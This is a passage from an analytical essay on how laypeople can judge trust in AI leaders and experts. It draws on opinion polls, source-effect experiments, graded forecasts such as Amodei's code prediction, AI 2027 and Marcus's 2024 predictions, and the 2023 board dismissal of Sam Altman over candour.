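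*These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that 24% of young Americans trust Amodei, compared with 29% for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Amodei has warned about AI more persistently than almost any other executive, but his low score may reflect his lower profile rather than what respondents thought of his warnings. The shares for "trust" and "don't trust" add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had to choose one even for executives they had never heard of. They would probably have chosen "don't trust" in those cases, which would hurt the less famous executives most.

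A January 2026 poll published by the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) shows how large this effect could be, because respondents could say they had no opinion. Of 1,801 respondents, 44% had no opinion of Altman, compared with 18% for Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg was more popular among all respondents, with 33% favourable against Altman's 26%, but Altman led by 47% to 40% among those who had an opinion. If everyone had had to choose, Altman might well have looked much worse than Zuckerberg.

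In April, Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) found that 31% of 2,000 adults were not familiar with him, and another 24% had neither a favourable nor an unfavourable view of him. Altman runs the company that makes ChatGPT, and other laboratory heads are presumably less well known. Many respondents seem to know too little about the executives' manner, interests or conduct to judge them as individuals, and probably judge them as a type, such as the rich head of a technology company.

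The public distinguishes between industries and between types of expert. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms but think far worse of tobacco and gambling companies. The public relations firm Edelman found a smaller difference in 2024, when it asked about innovation in general. According to Fortune (2024), 74% trusted scientists and 66% trusted "company technical experts", many of whom are scientists. Respondents appear to trust experts a little less when they work for a company.

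### Trusting friends instead

People trust those close to them more than any of these groups. Fortune (2025) reported Edelman's finding that people were about twice as likely to trust "someone like me" as to trust a chief executive or a government leader to tell the truth about AI. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measured net trust to use AI responsibly (the share of people who trust a group minus the share who distrust it). Only respondents themselves, their families and their friends had positive scores. AI companies scored −14, large technology companies −18 and news organisations −22.

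Trusting friends and family about AI is not local discrimination, even though people know them firsthand. Someone may know that a sister is honest and sensible, but she has probably never met Altman or Hinton and can only pass on what she has read about them. The low score for news organisations makes the problem worse, since outsiders rely on journalists for most of what they know about the speakers' interests and past claims.

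Computer scientists are closer to AI executives than most people are, but many judged them just as harshly. Axios' *Expert survey* (2023) reports that 56% of the computer science professors it surveyed at leading American research universities thought AI company leaders were somewhat or extremely disingenuous in calling for regulation. The professors could judge the technology better than the public, but most had probably never worked with these executives. Their answers concerned the leaders' motives for proposing rules, not whether AI is dangerous.

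### Able, but not on our side

A more detailed survey suggests that the public doubts AI experts' integrity more than their ability. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked representative samples of American adults to rate scientists. In November 2023, 1,538 people rated climate scientists. Samples of 1,555 people in February 2024 and 1,716 in February 2025 rated AI scientists and scientists in general.

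Respondents gave scores from 1 to 5 on 13 items, which the researchers group into five factors:

- Credibility is whether the scientists are competent and trustworthy and share the respondent's values.
- Prudence includes whether they cut corners or cause unintended consequences.
- Unbiasedness is whether their conclusions are free of bias.
- Self-correction is whether the field catches mistakes, takes responsibility for them and prevents fraud.
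- Benefit is whether the work helps the country and the respondent.

AI scientists scored lower overall than the other two groups, and their ratings did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025. Some of the average scores are below. Higher numbers always mean a better opinion.

| | Climate scientists, 2023 | Scientists in general, 2025 | AI scientists, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.83 | 3.91 | 3.65 |
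| Trustworthy | 3.62 | 3.56 | 2.97 |
| Share my values | 3.31 | 3.19 | 2.67 |
| Unbiased in their own area | 3.31 | 3.24 | 2.79 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.99 | 2.85 | 2.33 |

Walter and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to unintended consequences, where AI scientists got their lowest score and were 0.66 points behind climate scientists. But the gaps on trustworthiness (0.65) and shared values (0.64) were almost as large, so the emphasis on consequences seems a little too strong. The gap on competence was only 0.18.

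The low score for unintended consequences is also hard to interpret as distrust of the people giving warnings. Someone who believed Hinton's warnings about AI would have good reason to give AI scientists a low score on this item. The survey question was about AI scientists as a group, so the results don't distinguish opinions of those who build the systems from opinions of those who warn about them or dismiss the warnings. Some respondents may have been thinking of executives.

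Political differences in ratings of AI scientists were surprisingly small. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, but the difference for AI scientists was 0.48 in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. If people were simply adopting their party's opinion, as Levy's account of borrowed trust suggests, the gap should have been larger. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Walter said that AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

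That may be changing. Axios (2026) reported in May that the partisan gap in OpenAI's reputation had grown from 1 point in 2024 to 12. John Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, said that every AI firm in its survey except Anthropic had shifted to the right. In the October poll, about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. These questions concern companies and the speed of development, so the opinions Walter and colleagues measured may have moved less. But party loyalty probably explains more of what people think about an AI company than it did two years ago.

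### Does it matter who is speaking?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. A national poll that July found that 70% of voters supported the statement (cited in Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

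Researchers asked 1,101 Americans recruited online whether they agreed with the statement and why, then sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed. The most common reason, which 36% gave, was that other problems mattered more. About 23% said that AI would not cause extinction, and 22% that it was not a threat yet. Roughly 9% thought people would keep AI under control, and 3% mentioned science fiction. The recurring themes did not include dishonesty or self-interest among the signatories, though the researchers recorded even an objection that only two people made, that AI has no physical body. This suggests that distrust of the speakers is not a common reason for rejecting such warnings, since people who disagreed would probably have mentioned it.

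This is decent evidence that people seldom give distrust as their reason, but it doesn't prove that distrust had no influence. Respondents may not have known who had signed the statement, and people often don't know why they believe things. The most common objection was also partly about the recommendation rather than the forecast.

Experiments can test the speaker's influence without relying on people's accounts of their own reasons. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a short text about AI's environmental effects or no text. The text described either how AI can save energy or how much electricity it uses. Half of the texts came from a scientist and half from a journalist reporting scientists' findings.

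Participants then rated whether AI would be good or bad for the environment on a scale from −100 to 100. People who had read nothing averaged 8.5. The favourable text raised this by 20.4 points when it came from the scientist and 20.7 when it came from the journalist. The unfavourable text lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points respectively. Ratings therefore depended heavily on the content of the text and hardly at all on its source. The scientist and the journalist had significantly different effects on only one outcome, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. Brodeur and colleagues measured more than a dozen outcomes, so that difference could easily be due to chance. They also cite an earlier experiment on home heating, in which it made no difference which of four messengers people heard, though the messengers differed in knowledge and trustworthiness.

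The unfavourable texts were about energy, but they also made people about 10 points more pessimistic about AI's overall effect on humanity. People's opinions on this larger question may depend partly on the bad news about AI they have read recently.

If the messenger matters this little for AI risk, people could distrust executives and still accept their warnings, which would help explain the Quinnipiac results. But the experiment was about energy, and neither messenger had anything obvious to gain. Readers may also have trusted the journalist because the findings came from scientists. A more relevant test would give people the same warning about extinction from Amodei, from Hinton after he left Google, and from someone with no connection to AI. It would also give them the same reassurance from Huang and from an academic.

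### One hour with a safety researcher

Greg Kestin and Soares measured how hearing one speaker at length affects people. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the argument of his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

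Before and after the event, attendees took an anonymous survey in which they chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two surveys the researchers could match, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average rose less, from about 50% to 57%. Most people did not change their answer, while 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered theirs.

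Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard a little about the subject before, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the 10 self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it, although two people are too few to show much. The newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

These people were not typical outsiders. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate at the start was around 50%. AI researchers gave a median of 5% in a 2023 survey that asked a similar question without the assumption about unimpeded companies. About 180 people attended, so the matched group was about half the audience. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if those who were unimpressed were more likely to skip the second, the results overstate the change. Kestin and Soares acknowledge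 that some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the talk, and one of the two researchers was measuring his own persuasiveness.

Even a perfect sample would not show why people changed their minds. They may have found the argument good, thought Soares was sincere, or been impressed that he had an answer for every objection. No comparison group heard another speaker make the same case, or heard a skeptic for an hour. Newcomers might have moved just as readily towards LeCun's view.

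### Why the amount of trust doesn't show whether it is deserved

A poll can show what share of AI leaders people trust without showing whether they trust the right ones. Suppose that 5 of 20 leaders are candid. Perceptive listeners trust exactly those 5, while other listeners trust 5 at random, of whom one or two are candid on average. Both groups would tell a pollster that they trusted 25% of the leaders, but only the first group's trust would help anyone decide whom to believe.

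No one knows whether 24% is too little trust or too much, because that depends on how many of the leaders are candid. Residents near Sellafield had good reasons to distrust the plant's spokesmen, but a poll would have recorded the same distrust if the residents had merely been prejudiced.

The size of the majority doesn't add much evidence either. Most of the 74% of Americans who express little or no trust have heard about the same few events from similar reports, so their agreement is much weaker evidence about the leaders' conduct than agreement among that many separate witnesses would be.

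The survey questions are also vague. In November 2026, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans about the leaders of major AI companies. A respondent who answers "not very" might mean that the leaders lie, put profit before safety, or keep getting their forecasts wrong. Asking whether someone will "act responsibly on AI" is more precise, but it concerns future conduct, and a leader could be frank about the danger and still handle it badly.

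To find out whether the public's trust is well placed, pollsters would have to ask about specific claims that can be checked later. For example, they could ask which of two executives people believe about what next year's models will do, or about whether a company finished its safety tests before a release. Once the facts were known, researchers could count how often the more trusted executive had been right.

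## Forecasts as a record that anyone can check

The residents around Sellafield learned whom to distrust by comparing what officials said with what happened next. Anyone can do the same with a dated, published forecast, without meeting the forecaster. A journalist writing in Vox found that François Chollet and Dwarkesh Patel, who both knew the field well, disagreed about how fast AI was progressing. The journalist knew less than either of them and turned to the results of a forecasting tournament. Goldman's case for track records supports this approach. Many forecasts about AI have recently come due.

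### A tournament with some of the answers in

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field or superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records. They answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and could earn rewards for accuracy and for persuasive argument. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* summarises how they did.

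Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. These are the probabilities that each group gave to results that later occurred.

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
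| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts did worse on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so success on AI questions alone may reflect a general optimism about technology.

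Participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile. But the typical participant did not beat a rule that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The institute points out that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that continued to change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat the trend. For an outsider, the median of several forecasts is probably a safer guide than the forecast of the most impressive-seeming expert.

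The institute also found no statistically significant correlation between how well people did on the short-run questions and their views of the long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero.

Ignoring this result could make the AI questions look more useful than they are. According to Longterm Wiki, the experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A listener who trusted both groups equally might average these and get about 1.7%. On average, the experts gave the actual AI results about 2.5 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If short-run success carried over to long-run judgement, the listener would therefore give the experts 71% of the weight and get 2.2%. Multiplying the ratios for all four results would give the experts about 65 times as much weight as the superforecasters and raise the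 estimate to nearly 3%. But all four results were affected by language models improving faster than most people expected, so multiplying the ratios counts that surprise several times. The missing correlation also removes the main reason to adjust the weights.

Thirty-eight questions are too few to show that short-run accuracy never matters for long-run judgement. Some participants may also have been put in the wrong group. One participant, commenting at Astral Codex Ten, believed they had been wrongly counted as a superforecaster, and remembered someone in the group saying that no existential catastrophe could happen unless God decided to end the world.

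### Amodei and the code

In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. Outsiders can score the first claim, but almost any outcome is compatible with the second because of the word "may".

The forecast's six-month window ended in September 2025. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, interpreted the forecast charitably, as applying only to Anthropic. Redwood estimated that AI wrote about 90% of merged code (code accepted into a shared codebase) on a minority of teams, but closer to 50% across the company. The share would be higher if it included every useful script that people ran once and threw away.

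Redwood read the forecast as giving roughly a 65% chance of success within six months, and so a 35% chance of failure. A doubter who had put the chance of success at 20% would have given failure an 80% chance. The miss is therefore real but weak evidence for the doubter's view, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3.

Assessments of Amodei's forecast have changed since then. Jessica Taylor, who posts as jessicata and grades AI predictions every year, marked it false "in the relevant sense" because she doesn't think counting lines of code is informative. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the forecast in March 2026 as something likely to look laughable, but concluded that Amodei's main mistake was oversimplifying. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), citing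 the company's amended prospectus, puts Claude's share of contributions to the codebase at over 90% in September.

If those two figures measure the same thing, Anthropic probably reached 90% between 15 and 18 months after the forecast, about a year later than Amodei predicted. Redwood's guess of 9 to 15 months was closer, but still a little early. The figures don't show what happened at other companies, which Amodei's forecast may also have covered, since he said "the code" rather than "our code".

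The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much work it has taken over. According to the same prospectus, each Anthropic engineer added more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Some of that must be code nobody would have bothered to write by hand, and it raises AI's share without replacing anyone's work.

Redwood was more troubled by what Amodei said afterwards. In the autumn of 2025 he called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all the company's code, he said it was true on many teams. These statements bear on his candour and would matter even if the forecast had come true on time.

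Anthropic's larger forecast, made in 2025, was that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. A commenter on Taylor's list pointed out that this is easy to misread, because Nobel-winning discoveries take years, while Anthropic was describing tasks that take hours, days or perhaps weeks. AI's recent results in mathematics fit the forecast well, but the forecast covers most disciplines, and its deadline is still a few months away.

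### Musk and Altman on when it will arrive

Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. jessicata graded this mostly false. In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human at anything, might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". That deadline is the end of this month. In November the AI Futures Project, which expects very fast progress, gave only a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If even these forecasters don't think it has happened yet, Musk will almost certainly miss again. He deserves credit for making bold claims that were specific enough to be proven wrong, but two similar misses would be a good reason to give less weight to his next prediction of this kind.

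Altman said in 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably arrive during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. His date is clear, but AGI has no agreed definition. Of the others on Taylor's list, David Patterson defines it as AI that can do all jobs, while Victor Taelin defined it as an algorithm that can prove theorems in a proof assistant (a program that checks proofs) as competently as Taelin. AI has probably met Taelin's definition but clearly has not met Patterson's. Unless Altman says what he means by AGI, people who agree about what AI can do in 2029 could still disagree about whether he was right.

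OpenAI made a clearer forecast in 2025, and it was too cautious. The company expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares many such forecasts with what happened. He reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of questions in mathematics, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He also reports that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. A listener who assumes that company heads always exaggerate would have expected less progress than OpenAI forecast, when they should have expected more.

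### A scenario graded by its own authors

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, and several colleagues published "AI 2027", a detailed story of how AI might reach superintelligence within about three years. They included many numbers so that people could check it later. In February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the actual pace of change in each quantity with the pace in the story. They estimated that, overall, progress had been about 65% as fast as the story predicted.

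The accuracy of individual forecasts varied widely. The forecasters had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. They had imagined one company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but found the real lead was two months at most.

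The overall figure depends on how one averages. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions by topic before averaging, which gave 58–66%. Weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. The AI Futures Project explains that 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it thinks deserves less weight. That reason is sensible, and bias in their own favour doesn't explain the choice, because they picked the less flattering number. Still, a critic could quote 58% and an admirer 84% from the same post.

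The difficulty is clearer in one of the measurements, an estimate by the non-profit METR of the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as in a central path from the authors' model, but 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they originally published, which contained an error. Readers who had only the published curve would reasonably use the lower figure. By July 2026, with more data, the authors' overall estimate had risen to about 75%.

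Their timelines lengthened during 2025 and shortened in 2026. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with an automated coder would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened the timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They said that their earlier method had "huge weaknesses" because nobody knew what length of task corresponded to an automated coder.

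The largest revision came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of "AI 2027". They all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

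Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in their most aggressive model. They reported this themselves and began looking for the fault in the model. They deserve credit for their openness, but it does not make the model's failure less serious. The new date depends heavily on METR's estimate, which has a wide range and concerns one company, so the date should not yet count as a forecast that came true.

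"About 75% of the predicted pace" and "five months ahead" can both be correct, because the first averages many measurements and the second uses one. To score forecasters who revise this often, a reader has to pick a date and judge them by what they had published by then, because otherwise admirers will quote whichever version turned out best.

### Who picks the examples

When Alexander, who helped write "AI 2027", presented it to readers of his blog, he praised an essay Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the date could take the essay for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". That is impressive, but one would expect an ally to choose such an example.

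In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, chose examples for the opposite purpose, because he thought people were deferring too much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considers catastrophe close to certain and founded the institute where Soares works. Garfinkel recalled that around 1999 Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause extinction by default. In 2001 Yudkowsky had thought that his own small team might build a transhuman AI, probably by about 2008 or 2010. Later he was confident that a small project could make a sudden leap without much computing power. Garfinkel said that he was not offering a balanced survey.

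Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the worst of these predictions and had since disowned them. That is a fair defense of the first two. The third is more relevant because he held it for longer and it is closer to his present argument. It also looks wrong now, since the most capable systems have come from large companies using enormous amounts of computing power.

Yudkowsky did better on a forecast that fell due after Garfinkel wrote. In 2021 he gave at least a 16% chance that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who expected smoother progress, gave about 8%. AI reached the gold standard in July 2025, an outcome Yudkowsky had considered at least twice as likely as Christiano had. A listener who began at even odds between two forecasters would need four independent results like that, each favouring the same forecaster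 by a factor of 2, to reach about 94% confidence in that forecaster. Few public figures have that many clear, settled forecasts to compare with the same rival's. Some of their statements can hardly be scored. For example, Taylor's list includes a 2025 remark by Yudkowsky, which he called partly tongue-in-cheek, that five more years for humanity would be a lot of time.

At least one good example supports Huang's claim that all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years, but hospitals still train radiologists. He has also moved his estimate of when dangerous AI will arrive decades earlier. He expected too much of AI in the first case and apparently too little in the second, so a listener can't tell from "all wrong" which way to correct his forecasts.

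### What LeCun thought language models could not do

In January 2022 LeCun gave an example of something he thought a model trained on text would never learn, however powerful it became. If you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text explained this. Within little more than a year, chatbots were correctly answering what happens to the object.

LeCun picked the example himself, and anyone could try it. His defenders can still say that the example was unlucky and that his real point was about a deeper understanding of the physical world. Many later models have also trained on images, so their success isn't strictly a test of what text alone can teach.

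In 2023 he offered a mathematical argument. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, then the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would stay correct about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the false assumption that errors are irreversible. Current models often notice mistakes and go back, and coding agents run their own programs to find faults. LeCun might answer that these additions support his view that the basic design needed changing. A layperson can see that long answers have become reliable enough to be useful, but would struggle to say whether this proves LeCun wrong or results from the kind of change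 he recommended.

LeCun's claim in Seoul this October was narrower. He said that AI mostly reproduces what people already know, but he exempted mathematics and software. Narrowing a claim in response to evidence is reasonable, but it makes his record harder to score, particularly since few of his claims have dates. A claim that AI will never do something can be disproved at any time but never confirmed, and the reverse is true of an undated warning of disaster.

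### Marcus's seven predictions, marked twice

Marcus made seven predictions for 2024 and later awarded himself seven out of seven. At his request Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, marked the same list and gave him 3.25, though he allowed that a fair marker might go to four or, at a stretch, five. Both men accepted that AI companies had fought a price war and that nobody had found a robust cure for hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots invent. They disagreed most instructively about this prediction:

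> No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)

Marcus judges the prediction by GPT-5, which was to be OpenAI's next major model. In January 2024, forecasters on one prediction market gave a 76% chance that it would appear before 2025, but it did not. By that measure, the prediction was right when most people expected otherwise, and it earns a full point.

Habryka first considers the part of the prediction outside the brackets. In 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In December it announced one called o3, whose results were far beyond GPT-4's. Habryka counts that as a massive advance, whatever it is called, and gives the prediction a score of zero.

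Marcus and Habryka agree about what OpenAI released, and the score depends on whether the text in brackets defines "massive advance" or only gives an example of one. On Marcus's reading, the result depends partly on branding, because OpenAI could have called o3 "GPT-5". On Habryka's, it depends on how large an advance must be to count as massive, and some people in the discussion doubted that reasoning models would matter much. That doubt is hard to maintain after the mathematical results of 2026, so Habryka's view of the technology has held up well, though this doesn't establish what Marcus meant by his brackets.

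One participant in the discussion suggested a wording that would have avoided most of the argument. Marcus could have predicted that no system released in 2024 would use a larger initial training run to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. He would have been right, though fewer people would have disagreed with him beforehand.

Other predictions had similar problems. Marcus predicted 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level, and Habryka counted more than 20, using training compute as a rough guide. Marcus replied that his number had seemed surprisingly high at the time. He would have been right if he had written "at least seven". He also predicted "modest lasting corporate adoption", which nobody could score properly in January 2025 because of the word "lasting". Marcus said that companies had mostly run trials. By July 2026, according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic were together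 earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, which suggests that many of the trials led to lasting use.

Marcus's later record is mixed. He predicted that no single AI system would complete more than four of a published list of difficult tasks in 2025, and jessicata marked him correct. But in July 2025 he also dismissed as "pure fantasy" a forecast about AI's progress in mathematics by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Todd counts Schmidt among the few people who foresaw that progress.

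### Too much hype, or too little?

People who collect forecasts also disagree about whether overestimating or underestimating AI progress is more common. Taylor graded eleven predictions about 2025. One was correct, one was partly correct, and nearly all the others overestimated progress. In October 2026, Todd reviewed the previous 18 months and found that almost everyone had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most and AI experts less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

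Taylor and Todd sampled different people. Taylor collected striking public statements, and warns that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to be those who expect impressive results. Todd relied largely on panels of forecasters who all had to answer the same questions, including those whose forecasts were unremarkable. He also had most of 2026 to look at.

Two panels can give opposite impressions of how accurately people forecast the same test. In one survey, the median forecast was that AI would score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a result of 40.7%. Todd, on a different panel, predicted only 32% for the end of 2026, and most of that panel expected less. The results used to check forecasts can also change. Epoch had to raise its published figure for another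 test, on using a computer, from 66.3% to 72.6%.

Marking forecasts true or false hides how far off they were. Aidan McLau, one of the forecasters on Taylor's list, gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Taylor correctly marked this false, but AI seems to have solved one about nine months after the deadline. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for a feat like this was about 2054. That estimate was not yet due to be marked true or false in 2025, though it now looks too late by nearly three decades.

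### What a layperson can do alone

Collins and Weinel warn that weighing track records takes inside knowledge. Fleischmann's excellent record would have misled anyone who used it to judge cold fusion. The AI cases partly support this warning. An outsider can check whether GPT-5 appeared in 2024, but can't easily judge whether reasoning models were a larger advance than GPT-5 would have been. The date of Amodei's forecast is public, but deciding whether merged code was the right thing to count takes some understanding of how programmers work.

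Some forecasts can be checked with very little firsthand knowledge. Anyone can see that the superintelligence Musk predicted for 2025 did not arrive that year, and that AI reached gold at the Olympiad earlier than most forecasters expected. These cases are easy because the speaker gave a date and other people agree about the outcome. A list of forecasts assembled by an ally or a critic will probably be misleading even if every item is accurate, so it helps to choose which forecasts to check before looking up how they turned out, and to include dull ones. If a speaker has scored their own predictions, a second scoring by someone with different views is more informative than the speaker's own total.

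An outsider can also correct for a pattern in forecasts without understanding its cause. Todd found that one would have done quite well by assuming that whatever AI company leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about code fits at the slow end of that range. The rule came from a period of unusually fast progress and may not last. It also corrects only dates, so applying it to a warning of catastrophe would delay the predicted date without helping an outsider judge whether the catastrophe will happen.

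The tournament is the best test so far of whether good short-run forecasters deserve more trust about the long run. Its next batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts put the chance at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, the answers will come too late to help anyone decide whom to believe.

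## Laboratory leaders judged by colleagues and in court

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, who returned to the job less than a week later. The board's statement said that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). This was local discrimination, because the directors were judging his candour from their own dealings with him. No other such judgement against the head of an AI laboratory has left as many documents.

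The statement gave no examples, so outsiders guessed. Mollman (2023) reports that Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, agreed with someone online who suspected a "bombshell variable" that the public didn't know about. Most of the explanation came out later, through leaks, journalism and Musk's lawsuit. It included many small incidents and no obvious bombshell.

### A memo made of screenshots

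The directors relied heavily on Ilya Sutskever, a fellow director and OpenAI's chief scientist. In sworn testimony on 1 October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), he described a 52-page memo he had sent to the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman, and had been considering this for at least a year. He didn't send Altman a copy, because he expected him to find a way to make the discussions disappear.

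Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever's answers to OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy showed that he had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described. For example, the memo said that Y Combinator, a start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. When Eddy asked why he had not talked to the people he named, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

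Another part of the memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about what a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought about the company's Deployment Safety Board and a model called GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had not asked Kwon either. He had once thought he knew whether Altman wanted the model to go through that board, but later realised he had only heard about it from someone else. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

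He did not withdraw the accusation, and when Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no. He also drew on some direct experience, testifying that Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. That may have been lying, but a manager can also leave two people with different stories because he dislikes confrontation.

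The directors had found some things out for themselves. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an Atlantic article reporting that they already knew Altman had not been forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the safety board's protocols. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) reported that during talks about his return he offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views. The offer suggests he thought he had misrepresented them, but he was bargaining for his job, and Bloomberg's sources were anonymous.

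### Directors and technical colleagues

Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were using local discrimination, since they knew Altman mainly through board business and none of them built OpenAI's models. Sutskever's judgement was closer to domain-specific discrimination because he was a leading researcher who ran the laboratory with Altman. Under Collins and Weinel's ranking, his opinion should have been more reliable than theirs.

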